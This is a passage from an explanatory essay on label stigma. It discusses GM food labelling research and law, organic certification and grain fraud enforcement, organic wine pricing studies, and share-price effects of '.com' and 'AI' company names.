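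Supporters hoped the label would let shoppers choose. Carter and Gruère found that it was "virtually impossible" to find a labelled product in the EU or in Japan, which had a similar law. They explain that shoppers read the label as a warning, so food processors kept the GM content of their products below the threshold. A biscuit maker, for example, could buy conventional soya flour or use another ingredient.

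European firms mostly responded to the stigma of genetic modification by no longer using it. Concealment was risky because a laboratory could find modified DNA in many finished foods. Where processing destroyed that evidence, as in soya oil, the early rules mostly did not require a label. Carter and Gruère warned that extending the rules to such foods would invite undetectable fraud. Inspectors would have to rely on suppliers' records, and AI labelling laws have the same difficulty.

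The exemptions also meant that food without a label could still have been made using genetic modification. In 2003, makers in the EU and Japan did not have to label cheese made with GM enzymes, vegetable oils, soya sauce or many baked goods. Japan's law was looser still, applying only when GM material came from one of the top three ingredients and made up at least 5% of the total weight.

A few products in Britain carried the label. Soya cooking oil had always been on sale, and from 2004 its bottles had to state that it came from GM soya. The distributors told The Conversation's writer that this had no effect on sales, and one shopkeeper who stocked the oil did not know what GM meant. In 2015 a colleague of the writer found about 60 labelled products on the websites of the five largest supermarket chains. Nine were British pet foods. The rest were foods for people that seemed to come from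 North America or Israel, so British manufacturers were still avoiding the label on food for people.

The supermarkets had also promised not to sell pork or poultry from animals raised on GM feed. Asda dropped the promise for eggs and poultry in 2010, Morrisons followed in 2012, and by 2013 Waitrose was the only large chain still keeping it. The Conversation's writer noticed no reaction from shoppers and concludes that public interest had faded. This is weak evidence about stigma because the shops did not tell customers at the counter what the animals had eaten.

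### Canada's opposite rule

Canada did not require labels on GM food, but sellers could label food as non-GM. Gruère (2006), in *A preliminary comparison of the retail level effects of genetically modified food*, compared the results in Canadian and French shops. Gruère, Carter and Farzin (2008), in *What labelling policy for consumer choice?*, concluded that neither Canada's voluntary system nor Europe's mandatory one had given shoppers much, if any, additional choice. In their model, whether GM and non-GM versions of a food are sold side by side depends on the labelling policy, the type of product and how consumers see the technology.

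In 2003, Carter and Gruère had expected voluntary labels to create choice. If enough people wanted to avoid GM food, they argued, processors would supply it and advertise it, as organic farmers already did. They pointed to Canadian food companies that planned to label products as non-GM as soon as the rules allowed. The 2008 result implies that few companies did so in the first years. Canada still relies on voluntary labels, although more than 60 countries now require them, according to *Is it Time for Canada to Institute Mandatory Labelling* (Klein, Malla and Forestell, 2026).

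### Choice and autonomy

The philosophers Robert Streiffer and Alan Rubel argued in *Choice Versus Autonomy in the GM Food Labeling Debate* (2003) that choice, informed choice and autonomy are different things, and that counting labelled products in shops measures only choice. Large majorities of Americans told pollsters they wanted mandatory labels, and Streiffer and Rubel did not think narrow economic considerations gave Congress enough reason to go against their wishes.

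The distinction matters most to a shopper who refuses GM food on principle. If the law requires GM food to be labeled, this shopper can avoid it even when no product carries a label, because the lack of a label then indicates that a product is not GM. The shopper also loses nothing if stores carry no GM food.

In their reply, Carter and Gruère (2003) accepted that autonomy is a reason to prefer mandatory labels to no labels at all. But they argued that voluntary non-GM labels also let shoppers who object to GM food on principle avoid it, while keeping cheaper GM products on sale for everyone else. A mandatory label that drives GM food out of the shops suits everyone only if all consumers would pay more to avoid it. Carter and Gruère cited a French study in which some consumers were willing to buy GM products at a lower price.

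They also distrusted the polls. Nearly everyone says yes when asked if they want more information, and few polls mention that the labels could cost money or that labelled products might never appear. In Oregon in 2002, 73% of voters rejected a mandatory label.

Carter and Gruère make the stronger argument about choice, but it depends on common, reliable non-GM labels, which Canada did not have. The exemptions also weaken the opposing argument, because principled shoppers could infer much less from a missing label than they might have thought. Siipi and Uusitalo (2008), in *Consumer Autonomy and Sufficiency of GMF Labeling*, argued that even the EU's labels were not enough to respect shoppers' autonomy, since shoppers also needed relevant, understandable information about genetic modification.

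### Vermont and the Non-GMO Project

The United States had no mandatory label in these years, but it developed the kind of absence label that Carter and Gruère had in mind. In 2010 the Non-GMO Project, a nonprofit, began to certify foods with no more than 0.9% GM content. Its checkers trace ingredients, require suppliers to keep them separate, and test samples in laboratories. More than 60,000 products have earned its label, and sales of food with a certified non-GMO label passed $26 billion in 2019.

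Meanwhile, campaigners in several states pressed for a presence label. Voters in California, Washington, Oregon and Colorado rejected the idea. Connecticut and Maine passed laws that would take effect only if enough other states did the same, which never happened. Vermont's Act 120, passed in 2014, had no such condition. From 1 July 2016, makers had to label food with more than 0.9% GM ingredients by weight, or pay $1,000 a day for each product.

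Large food companies had spent millions of dollars fighting state laws requiring GM labels. In March 2016, after the US Senate failed to pass a bill replacing these laws with a voluntary label, General Mills, Kellogg's, Mars, ConAgra and PepsiCo announced that they would label their GM products in every state. They used small type and did not publicise the change. Congress then passed a national law, which overrode Vermont's less than a month after it took effect.

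American companies thus used the labels that European companies had avoided. This was probably because GM ingredients were far more common in the United States. GM cereals from the three largest makers accounted for more than 80% of the cereal sold in grocery stores. Replacing the ingredients would have been expensive, and because nearly every box had a label, the labels gave shoppers little reason to choose one cereal over another.

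### What shoppers did in Vermont

Adalja and colleagues studied breakfast cereal sales during this period. They combined scanner records from 10,456 grocery stores between 2012 and 2017 with the Non-GMO Project's list of certified products, which let them separate the effect of the political campaign from that of the label that followed.

They began with 55 certified cereals that were new to the stores between January 2013 and June 2016. As a measure of local interest, they took how often people in each state searched Google for "GMO". The index runs up to 100, a value that Vermont reached in July 2016. They estimated:

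product's share of cereal sales = β × search interest + product effect + store effect + month effect + error

The three effects control for popular products, unusual stores and seasonal changes. β measures how much more of a new non-GMO cereal people bought where and when they were searching more. In the six months after a product arrived, each extra point on the index was associated with 0.0113 percentage points more market share, a substantial increase for products that averaged about 0.3% of sales each.

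From this result, Adalja, Liaukonyte and colleagues (2023) estimated in the published version, *GMO and non-GMO labeling effects*, that interest in GMOs explained 36% of the new cereals' sales. This figure is only a rough guide because it compares actual sales with those in an imaginary state where nobody searched for GMOs. They also made a more realistic comparison for 17 cereals introduced while states were debating a label. They estimated that these cereals' average share would have been 0.46% without the extra interest, compared with the actual 0.65%.

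Prices and the number of products on sale did not vary with search interest, so cheaper or more plentiful non-GMO cereals do not explain the result. Searches a year later also did not predict sales, which is reassuring because later interest cannot affect earlier purchases. A third factor, such as local news about farming, could still have caused both the searches and the purchases.

Adalja and colleagues looked more closely at Vermont using a method called synthetic control. They built a synthetic Vermont from counties in Maine, another New England state, weighted so that together they matched the real Vermont's sales, prices and range of cereals before May 2013. That month Vermont's House passed the bill, and it became clear that only Vermont would have an unconditional law. Any later gap between the real and synthetic Vermont measures what happened in Vermont but not in Maine.

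By March 2016, before any GM label had appeared, the share of non-GMO cereals had risen by about 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in its synthetic control. This was a large increase, since non-GMO cereals made up only about 4% of sales in the states with label campaigns. Growth was also faster in stores on Vermont's side of the border than in stores across it in the same television markets. Adalja and colleagues attribute the increase to local campaigns and the state's public consultations on how to apply the law, and the organisers they interviewed described many face-to-face events.

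The mandatory label then had no detectable further effect. Adalja and colleagues compared February to June 2016 with July to December. Relative to synthetic Vermont, the share of GM cereals in Vermont's purchases rose by 1.7 percentage points and the share of non-GMO cereals fell by 0.6, but neither change was statistically significant.

This test is weaker than it looks because the companies had started to label GM cereals across the country in April 2016. Shoppers in Maine therefore saw the same boxes as those in Vermont, and the "before" period already included some labels. Adalja and colleagues moved the starting date to April and got similar results, but the comparison still measures mainly whether Vermonters reacted more than others. It also covers only small print on familiar cereals over six months. Within those limits, the estimates are precise enough to rule out a large shift away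 from labelled cereal. The margin of error allows for a loss of two or three percentage points from a share of around 80%.

### Why surveys found much larger effects

Before Vermont, researchers had mostly measured the stigma by asking people what they would pay, or by having them bid on or choose between foods in a laboratory. Adalja and colleagues cite reviews of hundreds of such studies, in which people on average offered over 40% more for non-GM food than for the GM version. The results varied widely, and one review of 51 studies found that much of the variation came from how researchers asked the question.

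A premium of that size does not fit how shoppers had bought tomato purée. If the GM purée was 18% cheaper, the ordinary one cost about 22% more. Anyone willing to pay 40% extra to avoid GM food should have bought the ordinary tin, yet many people chose the GM one. Those purchases were in 1996, before the campaigns, so they don't show what shoppers would have paid in 1999.

Cereal purchases in Vermont offer a better comparison. Part of the gap between survey answers and purchases comes from attention, since a survey asks people directly about the GM label, which a shopper in a hurry may never read. People may also describe the buyer they would like to be. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, students who disliked GM food chose the same food whether or not it carried a label.

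The Non-GMO mark is another part of the explanation. By 2016, shoppers who strongly objected to GM ingredients could already find certified cereals, and many had switched. They could reasonably assume that an unmarked box contained GM maize or sugar, so the new label gave them no new information. This is close to the unraveling argument, in which non-users disclose and buyers infer that everyone else is a user. But it worked only for people who cared enough to learn the mark. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales* (2022), Aaron Adalja said the lack of an effect made sense in hindsight because the older label had let consumers sort themselves.

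For that reason, the Vermont result does not show that stigma had disappeared. Some shoppers paid more to avoid GM ingredients. Non-GMO cereals cost roughly 20% more per ounce than GM cereals from the three largest makers, although that gap also reflects other differences between the cereals, such as Kashi's whole grains.

### Whether the label reduced opposition

A second Vermont study measured attitudes instead of purchases. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, reported that opposition to GM food fell by 19% after the label appeared, although the companies had feared it would rise.

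Kolodinsky and Lusk combined 7,871 survey responses from five dates, three before the law took effect and two after. Vermont respondents were asked by telephone whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, while respondents elsewhere in the country were asked online how concerned they were about GM food as a health hazard. Both groups answered on a scale from one to five, with five the most negative. Kolodinsky and Lusk argue that the different questions do not matter because the study compares changes over time, not levels.

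| Survey | Vermont: opposition | Rest of the US: concern |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Average opposition in Vermont fell by 0.24 points after the law and rose by 0.04 elsewhere, so the simple estimate is that the label reduced opposition by 0.28 points. The headline figure of 19% comes from a model that assumes each place would have continued on its earlier trend. Because opposition in Vermont had been rising before the law, this assumption increases the estimated reduction to 0.59 points. Kolodinsky and Lusk get 19% by dividing 0.59 by the level of opposition after labelling. The more usual method, dividing by the level the model predicts without labels, gives 16%.

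The table suggests a more cautious reading. Opposition in Vermont peaked in March 2016, when the arguments over the law were at their height, and most of the fall is from that peak. Between March 2014 and March 2017, opposition in Vermont changed by only 0.03, and concern elsewhere did not change at all. The label may have calmed people, or the end of the political argument may have. Two surveys after the event cannot separate these explanations. The national labels also weaken the comparison, because many people in the comparison group had been able to see the same words on their cereal since April 2016. Leaving out five states near Vermont, as Kolodinsky and Lusk did in one check, does not solve this problem.

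They suggest that labels give people a feeling of control, which makes a risk seem smaller. In a Purdue University news release by Wallheimer, Jayson Lusk offered another explanation, that shoppers saw the label on brands they already trusted and decided the ingredients must be acceptable. The data do not directly support either explanation. Quality Assurance Magazine contrasted the study with a survey by the International Food Information Council, published a week earlier, in which the federal government's proposed label had increased consumers' concern.

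Neither of the two Vermont studies found that the label scared people. Their findings on timing are also compatible. Opposition rose between 2014 and early 2016, while Vermonters were moving to non-GMO cereals faster than people in Maine. After July 2016 opposition fell, but purchases did not change significantly. People whose opposition softened may have been buying ordinary cereal all along, and those who had already switched may have kept buying non-GMO cereal.

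Kolodinsky and Lusk say that no campaigns accompanied Vermont's law, since the legislature passed it without a public vote. Adalja and colleagues give a more convincing account, because they interviewed people who ran campaigns there, and Google searches in Vermont rose well above Maine's. If those campaigns raised opposition before July 2016, some of the later fall that Kolodinsky and Lusk found was the campaigns' influence wearing off.

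### The word "bioengineered"

The law that replaced Vermont's, the National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard, became compulsory on 1 January 2022. It used the term "bioengineered" instead of the more familiar "GMO" and "genetically modified". Companies had to disclose a bioengineered food or ingredient, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) let them do so in words, with a symbol, through a digital link such as a QR code, or by text message.

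Howell, Newcomb and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Consumer Perceptions of Genetically Modified Foods*, describe the new word, "bioengineered," as an attempt to clear up shoppers' uncertainty. Adalja and colleagues doubted that shoppers would connect it with GMOs, and they expected many never to see a disclosure behind a QR code. A company could therefore obey the law without informing many of its customers. Sony had also made a label easy to miss by printing "Made in Japan" as small as it could, but here the government itself had offered the QR code as an option.

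The rule also exempted highly refined ingredients if tests could not detect modified genetic material in them. The exemption covered corn oil and beet sugar, which are among the main ways GM crops reach American food. *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (Zimmerman, 2026) gives crisps and sodas as examples of products that did not have to carry the label.

Food retailers and campaign groups sued, and the parties in the Ninth Circuit's *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025) show who stood to gain from each kind of label. Natural Grocers, other natural food shops and the National Organic Coalition, whose members sell food without GM ingredients, wanted the presence label to cover more of their competitors' products. The American Farm Bureau Federation and two sugar beet associations joined the government's side to keep it narrow.

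A district court had rejected most of the challenge in 2022, finding the digital options unlawful but leaving them in force. On 31 October 2025 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled 3–0 that the USDA could not exempt refined foods just because tests detected no modified material. The judges held that "non-detectability" is not legally the same as a finding that the food contains no such material, according to the University of Arkansas Division of Agriculture's *9th Circuit Court tells USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service to rework bioengineered food*. They also held that the lower court should have struck down the digital provisions, but they let the word "bioengineered" stand, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Sends USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service (AMS) Back to Drawing Board* (2025).

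On 3 August 2026 the district court ordered the USDA to rewrite the rule before 2028, refusing its request for another year. Companies can no longer meet the requirement with a QR code alone. In *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026), the Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, called the order a major victory for consumers.

The exemption could partly return in another form. DTN's *GMO Labeling Rule Must Change by 2028* (2026) reports that the appeals court left the USDA free to decide how much modified material a food may contain before it needs a label, and refined sugar and oil contain very little. The department told the court in mid-2026 that it expected to issue a final rule by the end of the year, according to *USDA Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rulemaking Timeline*. If the USDA extends the label to refined ingredients, the Vermont evidence suggests that sales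 will change little. Most of the shoppers who care have had the Non-GMO mark since 2010, and many of the others may still not recognise the word "bioengineered".

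## Organic food

The "organic" label mostly promises that certain things are absent, although the word sounds like a presence label. Under the American standard, farmers may not use sewage sludge, genetically modified seed or most synthetic pesticides. Shoppers could therefore use the label to avoid GM food years before the Non-GMO Project mark existed. The reputation of organic food also moved in the opposite direction from that of GM food, as a fringe idea became a label valuable enough to fake. On wine, though, the word "organic" seems to have lowered the price.

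### From many standards to one

In the early 1920s the Austrian philosopher Rudolf Steiner popularised biodynamic farming, which uses no synthetic fertilisers or pesticides and schedules work partly by the positions of the planets. Supporters founded the Demeter Association in 1928 to promote it, and its American branch certified its first farm in 1982 (Delmas and Grant, *Eco-Labeling Strategies*, 2008). Other certifiers, some private and some run by states, inspected ordinary organic farms.

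Each certifier had its own standard, and though these mostly overlapped, small differences caused trouble for foods with several ingredients. If one body had certified the tomatoes in a sauce and another the basil, they could disagree over whose rules applied to the sauce. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, such problems led organic producers and processors to ask for a national standard in the 1980s. Unlike the companies that fought GM labels, organic producers were selling something their customers wanted, and a label with one meaning would be worth more to the producers.

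Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990. The USDA then took ten years to finish the detailed rules, and its last proposal drew 40,774 public comments. The rules took effect on 21 October 2002, when every certifier also needed USDA accreditation. Many certifiers were already following the outline in the 1990 law.

American organic sales grew from $3.4 billion in 1997 to $76.6 billion in 2025, according to the Organic Trade Association, the industry's trade body. The most recent figures are from its report *A Data-Driven Look at the Organic Industry's Next Growth Chapter* (2026). Food made up $70.1 billion of the 2025 total, which was 6.1% of the American food market. The national standard did not cause all of this growth, because the market was already expanding in the 1980s.

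### What a certifier checks

Organic certification covers how food is produced, not the food itself. A farm describes its methods in a written plan, and the certifier reviews the plan, visits at least once a year and checks the records. Laboratory tests can detect traces of some banned chemicals, but testing a carton of eggs can't show what the hens ate.

The business chooses and pays its certifier. Before 2002, some certifiers competed to be the strictest, since a tougher standard gave their clients more credibility. The Scholars Strategy Network describes a fear that a uniform standard would reverse this competition, because every certifier would offer the same label and farms could shop around for the most lenient certifier.

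Buyers pay more for organic grain, which looks like any other grain, so sellers have a strong temptation to overclaim. Long supply chains make them less likely to be caught. In *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), the USDA follows a load of organic corn from a certified farm to a carton of eggs. A trucker takes the corn to a grain elevator, where it is mixed with corn from other farms. A trader buys it and resells it through a broker to a grain supplier, and the buyer and seller never learn each other's names. The supplier mixes it with imported corn and sells it to a feed mill, which sells feed to an egg farm. Under the old rules, the trader, the broker, the importer's broker and the egg distributor did not need certification, so no inspector looked at their books.

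### The Missouri grain fraud

Randy Constant, a farmer and grain seller from Chillicothe, Missouri, had certified organic fields in Missouri and Nebraska. From 2010 to 2017 he told customers that the grain he sold came from those fields. Some of it came from other growers who did not farm organically, some came from the certified fields but he had allowed banned chemicals on them, and some was a mixture of organic and ordinary grain. He sold much of the grain through Jericho Solutions, a brokerage he owned in Iowa.

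He sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain for at least $142 million and falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa in *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019). In 2016 his sales equalled about 7% of the organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the United States.

Most of the grain became feed for chickens and cattle, and farmers sold the meat and other products as organic. One false statement at the start of the chain therefore made many later labels false, although the people who attached those labels probably believed them. Honest organic growers lost money because they had to compete with cheap grain falsely sold as organic.

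In August 2019 a federal judge sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $120 million. Three Nebraska farmers who had received over $10 million from him were sentenced to 3, 20 and 24 months, and a fifth man later received nearly two years. Constant died within days of the sentencing, as The Counter reported in *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019).

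The penalty was severe, but Constant had little reason to expect it. Prosecutions for food fraud are rare, according to The Counter, and his scheme lasted seven years. The certificate also helped him, since he could show customers genuine paperwork for his fields. In a related case, the U.S. Department of Justice attributed most of the loss to grain he had bought from other farmers. An inspector who only walked through his fields would have missed that grain. To catch it, someone had to compare what he sold with what his land could grow.

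### Stronger enforcement

New USDA rules, which businesses have had to follow since 19 March 2024, require that comparison. At each annual inspection, certifiers must carry out a mass-balance audit, which checks whether the organic goods a business sold match what it grew or bought. They must also trace products back to the previous certified business in the chain. This makes fraud harder to hide, because a seller's false records have to agree with another business's. Certifiers must also inspect at least 5% of their clients without warning.

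Most importers, brokers and traders now also need certification, which closes a loophole used in a South Dakota grain fraud. After the USDA revoked the certification of a grain seller's businesses, the people involved set up new brokerages, which didn't need certification. The seller pleaded guilty in a case involving $71 million of falsely labelled grain and oilseeds.

Every organic shipment entering the country now also needs an import certificate. In 2017 investigators found that three shipments of "organic" corn and soybeans from the Black Sea region, each weighing at least 36 million pounds, had started out as conventional crops at conventional prices. Before they discovered the fraud, about 21 million pounds of one shipment had reached customers, mainly as animal feed.

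Nobody knows how much organic food is fake, but the USDA infers something about the scale from the results of stricter checks. In 2018 and 2019 it compared Black Sea farms' sales with their plausible yields, among other checks, and at least 180 operations there, 60% of the total, lost their certification. In India it stopped accepting certifiers accredited by a government agency and made farms and processors apply again through its own accredited certifiers, and the number of certified operations fell from 4,023 to 1,471. The Black Sea figure is better evidence of false claims, since some Indian businesses may have dropped out only because applying again was expensive or their American sales were too small to justify it.

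At its lower discount rate, the USDA estimates that the new rules cost about $19 million a year and bring about $33 million a year in benefits. For comparison, Constant's sales averaged about $20 million a year, although his customers lost only the extra they paid for organic status. Under the new rules, certifiers still depend on fees from the businesses they inspect.

### Wine growers who leave the label off

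Constant claimed his grain was organic when most of it was not. Several years before his scheme began, some Californian wineries were paying for organic certification but leaving it off their bottles. Magali Delmas and Laura Grant, both then at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied whether this made sense.

Delmas and Grant collected 13,426 Californian wines from 1,495 wineries, with vintages from 1998 to 2005, from the database of the magazine *Wine Spectator*, whose tasters score wines out of 100 without knowing the producer. They matched the wines to lists of organic and biodynamic vineyards and asked each certified winery whether it mentioned the certification on the bottle. Only 314 wines, 2.3% of the total, used certified grapes. Twenty-eight wineries had certification, and a handful of others bought certified grapes. Sixteen wineries used the label, and their wines made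 up about a third of the certified ones.

Certified wines without the label had an average price of $40.54, compared with $37.65 for those with it and $35.48 for all wines. These averages mix good and bad regions and years, so Delmas and Grant estimated an equation of this form:

log(price) = b₁ × label + b₂ × certified + b₃ × tasting score + other features of the wine + winery effect + error

The other features include grape variety, region, vintage and the number of cases made. The winery effect controls for lasting differences between producers, such as how famous their names are. b₂ is then the premium for certified grapes in an unlabelled bottle, and b₁ is the further change when the bottle is labelled.

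Delmas and Grant reported a 13% price premium for certification (b₂ = 0.133) and a 20% loss from the label (b₁ = −0.200). A wine with both would sell for about 7% less than a comparable conventional wine, the figure Sullivan gives in *For California vintners, it's not easy being green*, a UCLA news article on the published version. But the combined effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the safer reading is that the label cancelled the premium. The pattern was clear in red wines and mid-priced wines, but they found no significant effect in whites.

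Lower quality does not explain the loss. In the blind tastings, certified wines scored 0.8 points higher than other wines, and most of that advantage came from the labelled ones.

### Why the label hurt

Delmas and Grant think buyers confused "organic wine" with "wine made from organically grown grapes." In the United States, organic wine contains no added sulfites, the preservatives that stop wine from spoiling. Wine made from organically grown grapes may contain them and keeps as well as any other wine. Grant told Sullivan that organic wine got a bad reputation in the 1970s and 1980s as "hippie wine" that soon turned to vinegar. In a 2006 survey of 400 Californians, only 19% knew the difference. Of those who had tasted organic wine, 55% thought well of its quality, compared with 31% of those who had not. Most people who did not know biodynamic wine associated the word "biodynamic" with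 genetic modification, which biodynamic farmers reject.

Health may also matter. People buy organic vegetables partly because they expect them to be healthier, but few choose wine for that reason. Vineyards don't look polluting either, so buyers may see little need for organic methods.

Buyers could not see the certification on unlabeled bottles, so the premium for those wines needs a different explanation. Several winemakers told interviewers that healthier soil gave better grapes. Growers may also learn better methods through certification, which gives them access to trade associations that can improve their standing. Organic vineyards yield roughly 20% to 30% less per acre, so some of the higher price may cover higher costs.

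Winemakers knew about the label's reputation. Tony Coturri, who grew certified grapes and added no chemicals to his wine, left "organic" off his bottles and called the word "a stigma." Mike Benziger preferred to let people taste his wine first and to explain biodynamics only if they asked how he had made it.

These growers hid their process, but exposure would have done them almost no harm, because a customer who learns that a good wine came from organic grapes has no reason to feel cheated. In the first section's model, L is then close to zero, so staying silent is the better choice even if the stigma is small. An illustrator who hides AI use can't count on such a mild reaction.

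The price result is less solid than its fame suggests. The study used the wineries' suggested retail prices, which show what winemakers expected buyers to pay. Because the model includes a winery effect, the estimates depend on the few wineries whose status changed over time or differed between their wines, and only 15 became certified during the period. Without the winery effect, the loss from the label shrank from 20% to 2% and was no longer statistically significant, and the premium for certification fell to about 5%.

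### Whether the result still holds

The finding about quality has held up. A 2016 study by Delmas and two colleagues, summarised in UCLA's *Eco-labels and quality in wine*, compared 74,148 Californian wines and found that certified wines scored 4.1 points higher on a scale that combined three magazines' ratings. A later study of French wines also found higher expert ratings for certified wines. Wines labelled organic still generally sell for about the same price as others, according to UCLA's *Evidence mounts that eco-friendly wine tastes better*.

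The finding about prices holds only partly and depends on what buyers already expect of the wine. In a choice experiment, Delmas and Lessem (2017) found that an organic label helped cheap wine from weaker regions and hurt expensive wine from famous ones. Participants did not distinguish between "organic wine" and wine from organic grapes, which supports the idea that the labels confuse buyers.

Abraben, Grogan and Gao (2017), in *Organic price premium or penalty?*, found a similar split among 444 Tuscan reds. Certified wines without the label sold for more than conventional ones when their ratings were low, but for less when their ratings were high. The lower price for highly rated wines conflicts with the Californian result, since shoppers could not see that these wines were certified. The study provides little evidence about the label itself, because only about 14 of the wines carried it,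 judging by the shares reported in Lab Manager's *Consumers Will Normally Pay More for Organic Products—but Not Wine*.

The largest recent study, *Regional Variations in the Returns to Credible Signals of Product Quality* (Frick, Kaimann and colleagues, 2026), analysed 51,069 German wines from 1,396 wineries in a leading wine guide between 2010 and 2017. It grouped regions by reputation and estimated how much more each kind of producer charged than a similar conventional one. The table converts these estimates to percentages and shows the premium for belonging to the VDP, an invitation-only association of elite wineries.

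| | Strong regions (Mosel, Nahe, Rheingau) | Middle regions (Baden, Franken, Württemberg) | Weaker regions (Pfalz, Rheinhessen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified organic | no clear premium | 6% | 5% |
| Certified biodynamic | no clear premium | no clear premium | 9% |
| Biodynamic by the winery's own account | no clear premium | no clear premium | 17% |
| VDP member | 17% | 10% | 10% |

Frick and colleagues argue that a label is most valuable when buyers have little other information about quality. A Mosel grower already has a famous region and perhaps a VDP membership, so organic certification adds little, while in Rheinhessen it sets a grower apart. The study did not record whether "organic" appeared on each bottle, so its results concern a winery's known methods. Frick and colleagues also caution that better winemakers may be more likely to choose these methods.

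The table also shows that uncertified biodynamic growers charged at least as much as certified ones, although anyone can make the claim for free. The guide's editors visited the wineries, which may have made these claims more believable than most. Waldrop, McCluskey and Mittelhammer (2017) found something similar for wines from California and Washington, where certified claims sometimes earned less than wineries' own uncertified claims.

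Delmas wanted the industry to explain organic grapes better to the public, but a 2019 experiment suggests that this could backfire. Oregon State University's *Study Published on Paying for Organic Wine by Prof. Nadia Streletskaya* reports that people would pay more for wine with an organic or organic-grape label. When the researchers explained the standards and methods, people would pay less for every wine, including conventional ones. When they also explained conventional winemaking, the amount people would pay recovered for organic wine but not for wine made from organic grapes, which most of the growers who want a better reputation sell.

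Growers also leave the label off for reasons unrelated to stigma. *Farm characteristics determine why a large share of organically produced wine is...* (Zachmann, McCallum and Finger, 2024) reports a survey of Swiss growers in which 50 of the 115 who said they farmed organically (43.5%) did not use an organic label. Those who earned most of their farm income from vines were much more likely to use one, and smaller farms were less likely to. Swiss farmers can collect government payments for organic methods without joining a private label scheme, and the main scheme costs at least 300 francs a year plus inspection fees. For a farm that sells a little wine on the side, the label may not be worth the money even if customers like it.

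## ".com" company names and "AI-powered" products

Some Californian wineries left a true label off their bottles because it seemed to lower the price. American companies in the late 1990s had the opposite incentive, because adding ".com" to a company's name raised its share price whether or not it did much business online. Since 2023, dozens of small companies have tried the same with "AI". Shoppers seem to like the word "AI" less than investors do, so a company can gain by using it with investors and avoiding it with shoppers.

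### Names that moved share prices

Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau published the best-known study of such names in 2001. They looked at 95 firms that added ".com" in 1998 and 1999, using an event study, a method that separates the effect of an announcement from the general movement of the market. For each day around the announcement, the researchers subtract the return they would have expected from the stock's actual return. The sum of these differences is the cumulative abnormal return:

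cumulative abnormal return = sum over all days of (actual return − expected return)

Shares of the ".com" firms gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around their name-change announcements, according to *Name Changes*, Rau's summary of his research. The gain did not shrink in the period that followed, and it was about the same regardless of how much a firm had to do with the internet.

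One innocent explanation for the gains is that investors took a new name as a sign of a new strategy and expected it to bring profits. If so, firms with a real internet business should have gained more than firms that had changed little except the name. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau found no such difference. However, other research from the same year found that investors reacted more strongly when a firm also made other strategic investments, so it is unclear how much the substance behind a name mattered.

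*Name changes as a bubble symptom*, a commentary by the portfolio manager Lamont, gives better evidence that investors react to the word itself. Shares of Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery company based in New Jersey, swung in March 2025 and January 2026 on news about the territory of Greenland, with which the company has no connection. The news contained nothing about the company's plans, so investors can only have been reacting to its name.

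Nearly all of the 95 firms traded over the counter, outside the main stock exchanges. Prices of very small companies often move wildly, and some of the 74% may have come from a few trades at prices most shareholders could not have got. A study of mutual funds by Rau, Cooper and Huseyin Gulen partly answers this objection because it measured the money that investors moved. Funds tended to add the name of an investment style that had recently done well, or drop the name of one that had done badly. Investors withdrew about 5% more than expected in the year before the change. The funds then attracted about 30% more than expected in the year after it, although their performance had not improved.

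After the crash of mid-2000, investors began rewarding firms for dropping ".com" from their names instead of adding it. Cooper, Khorana and colleagues (2005), in *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn*, found that far fewer firms were adding the suffix and a growing number were removing it. Firms that removed it had a cumulative abnormal return of about 64% over the sixty days around the announcement. Techdirt's *New Names Good For Dot-Coms* (2002) reported that firms that had added ".com" and later dropped it did best.

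The suffix had gone from prestigious to stigmatized in about two years. The evidence from removals is weaker than the evidence from additions, because a lot can happen to a firm in sixty days, and a firm that drops ".com" may also be telling investors that it has found a steadier business. Rau thinks managers time their name changes to exploit investors' moods.

Few of these firms needed to lie. A ".com" suffix is very hard to prove false, so the expected loss from exposure was close to zero and almost any premium made the name change worthwhile.

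### "AI" in company names

Fashions in company names are older than the internet. Lamont quotes the economist Burton Malkiel on the years from 1959 to 1962, when companies put garbled versions of "electronics" in their names. American Music Guild, which sold records and record players door to door, renamed itself Space-Tone before going public. Its shares rose to seven times their starting price within a few weeks. In December 2017 the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea became Long Blockchain, and its shares rose almost 300%.

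Lamont counted 33 companies on major American exchanges that had taken AI-themed names since 2023. Four did so in 2023, seven in 2024, 17 in 2025 and five in the first months of 2026. Several had previously named themselves after other trends. For example, The NFT Gaming Company became Gaxos.ai, and Global Mofy Metaverse became Global Mofy AI. As far as Lamont knew, most of the changes were not followed by a dramatic rise in share price.

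Share prices rose sharply after two of the 2026 name changes. Allbirds, a former shoe company, said that it was moving into AI and would become NewBird AI. Its shares rose 582% in a day, raising its market value from $22 million to $148 million. Soon afterwards Myseum, which had annual revenue of $550, announced that it would become Myseum.AI, and its shares rose 129%. Lamont has no reason to doubt that both companies meant to change their business, but he finds it implausible that the news was worth so much. He suggests that Allbirds appealed to amateur traders because it was already famous and had once been worth more than $3 billion.

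By July 2026 the Financial Times had found at least 28 US-listed companies that had rebranded around AI, and most of their early share-price gains had faded within months, according to the Yemeni news site المنتصف نت's report on the analysis, *غسل الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau had seen no such reversal after the ".com" name changes. Investors may have learned from earlier fashions, but the comparison is rough because the ".com" firms mostly traded outside the main exchanges, where a gain can last longer because few people trade the shares.

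### What regulators treat as AI washing

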